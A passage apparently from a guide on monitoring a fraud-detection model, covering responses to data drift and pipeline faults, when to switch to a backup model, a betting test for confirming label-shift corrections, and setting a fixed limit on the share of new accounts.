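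| An input has many missing values, but reproducing the fault barely changes the results | Keep scoring, and repair it after more harmful faults |
| Payments arrive in a currency the model has never seen | Use the backup rule and collect outcomes |
| New accounts rise to 40% of payments, and estimated mistakes rise to 460 | Collect outcomes for new accounts, retrain, and check that mistakes fall |
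| Investigators find more missed fraud, although the inputs look normal | Add a temporary rule for the new kind of fraud, and retrain on recent outcomes |
| New accounts rise to 16% of payments, and estimated mistakes rise to 244 | Keep the model and revise the requirement |

If the evidence is contradictory, Solozobov recommends more manual review or quick checks of the outcomes for a sample of recent decisions. This is usually better than retraining immediately, because retraining requires outcomes anyway and can build a pipeline fault into the next model.

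The team can decide whether to use a fallback by running the backup model on the same damaged reference data as the main one. Suppose each model holds 1,000 payments a day, and the backup, which ignores the hourly count, catches 140 of 200 frauds. The company should switch to the backup until the repair is done if the failed lookups have reduced the main model's catch to 120, but if the main model still catches 150, switching would let more fraud through.

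Some changes need only a correction to the scores. After the card leak, the team might propose multiplying the odds of fraud by about five, since fraud rose from 0.2% to 1% of payments. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) provides a way to check such a proposal with few outcomes. The check is a bet on the corrected probabilities against the original ones. For payments that follow a burst of others, the correction raises the probability of fraud from 7.4% to 28.8%. Each confirmed fraud therefore multiplies the money in the bet by 28.8/7.4, or about 3.9, and each honest payment multiplies it by 71.2/92.6, or about 0.77.

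If the correction is right, the money typically grows from one euro to 20 after about 15 of these payments. The team has to choose the correction before seeing the payments' outcomes, and the guarantee against false confirmation holds only if the original probabilities were accurate before the leak. Passing the test doesn't prove that five is the right number, because a correction in the right direction can pass even if it is too large or too small. Choi tested the method only in simulations, with a model that predicts quantities instead of yes-or-no outcomes.

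When a change turns out to be harmless, the team can use the estimate of harm to set a better limit. The fraud model has an error rate of 1% for new accounts and 0.1% for the rest, so if new accounts make up a share *s* of payments, it makes an expected 100 + 900*s* mistakes per 100,000 payments. To keep this below 250, *s* must stay below about 17%. The original requirement allowed the share to differ by 5 points from its average over the previous four weeks, so it raised an alarm at a harmless 16% and would have missed a slow rise to 40%. A fixed limit of 17% avoids both problems as long as the two error rates stay the same, which the team has to recheck whenever a new set of outcomes is complete.
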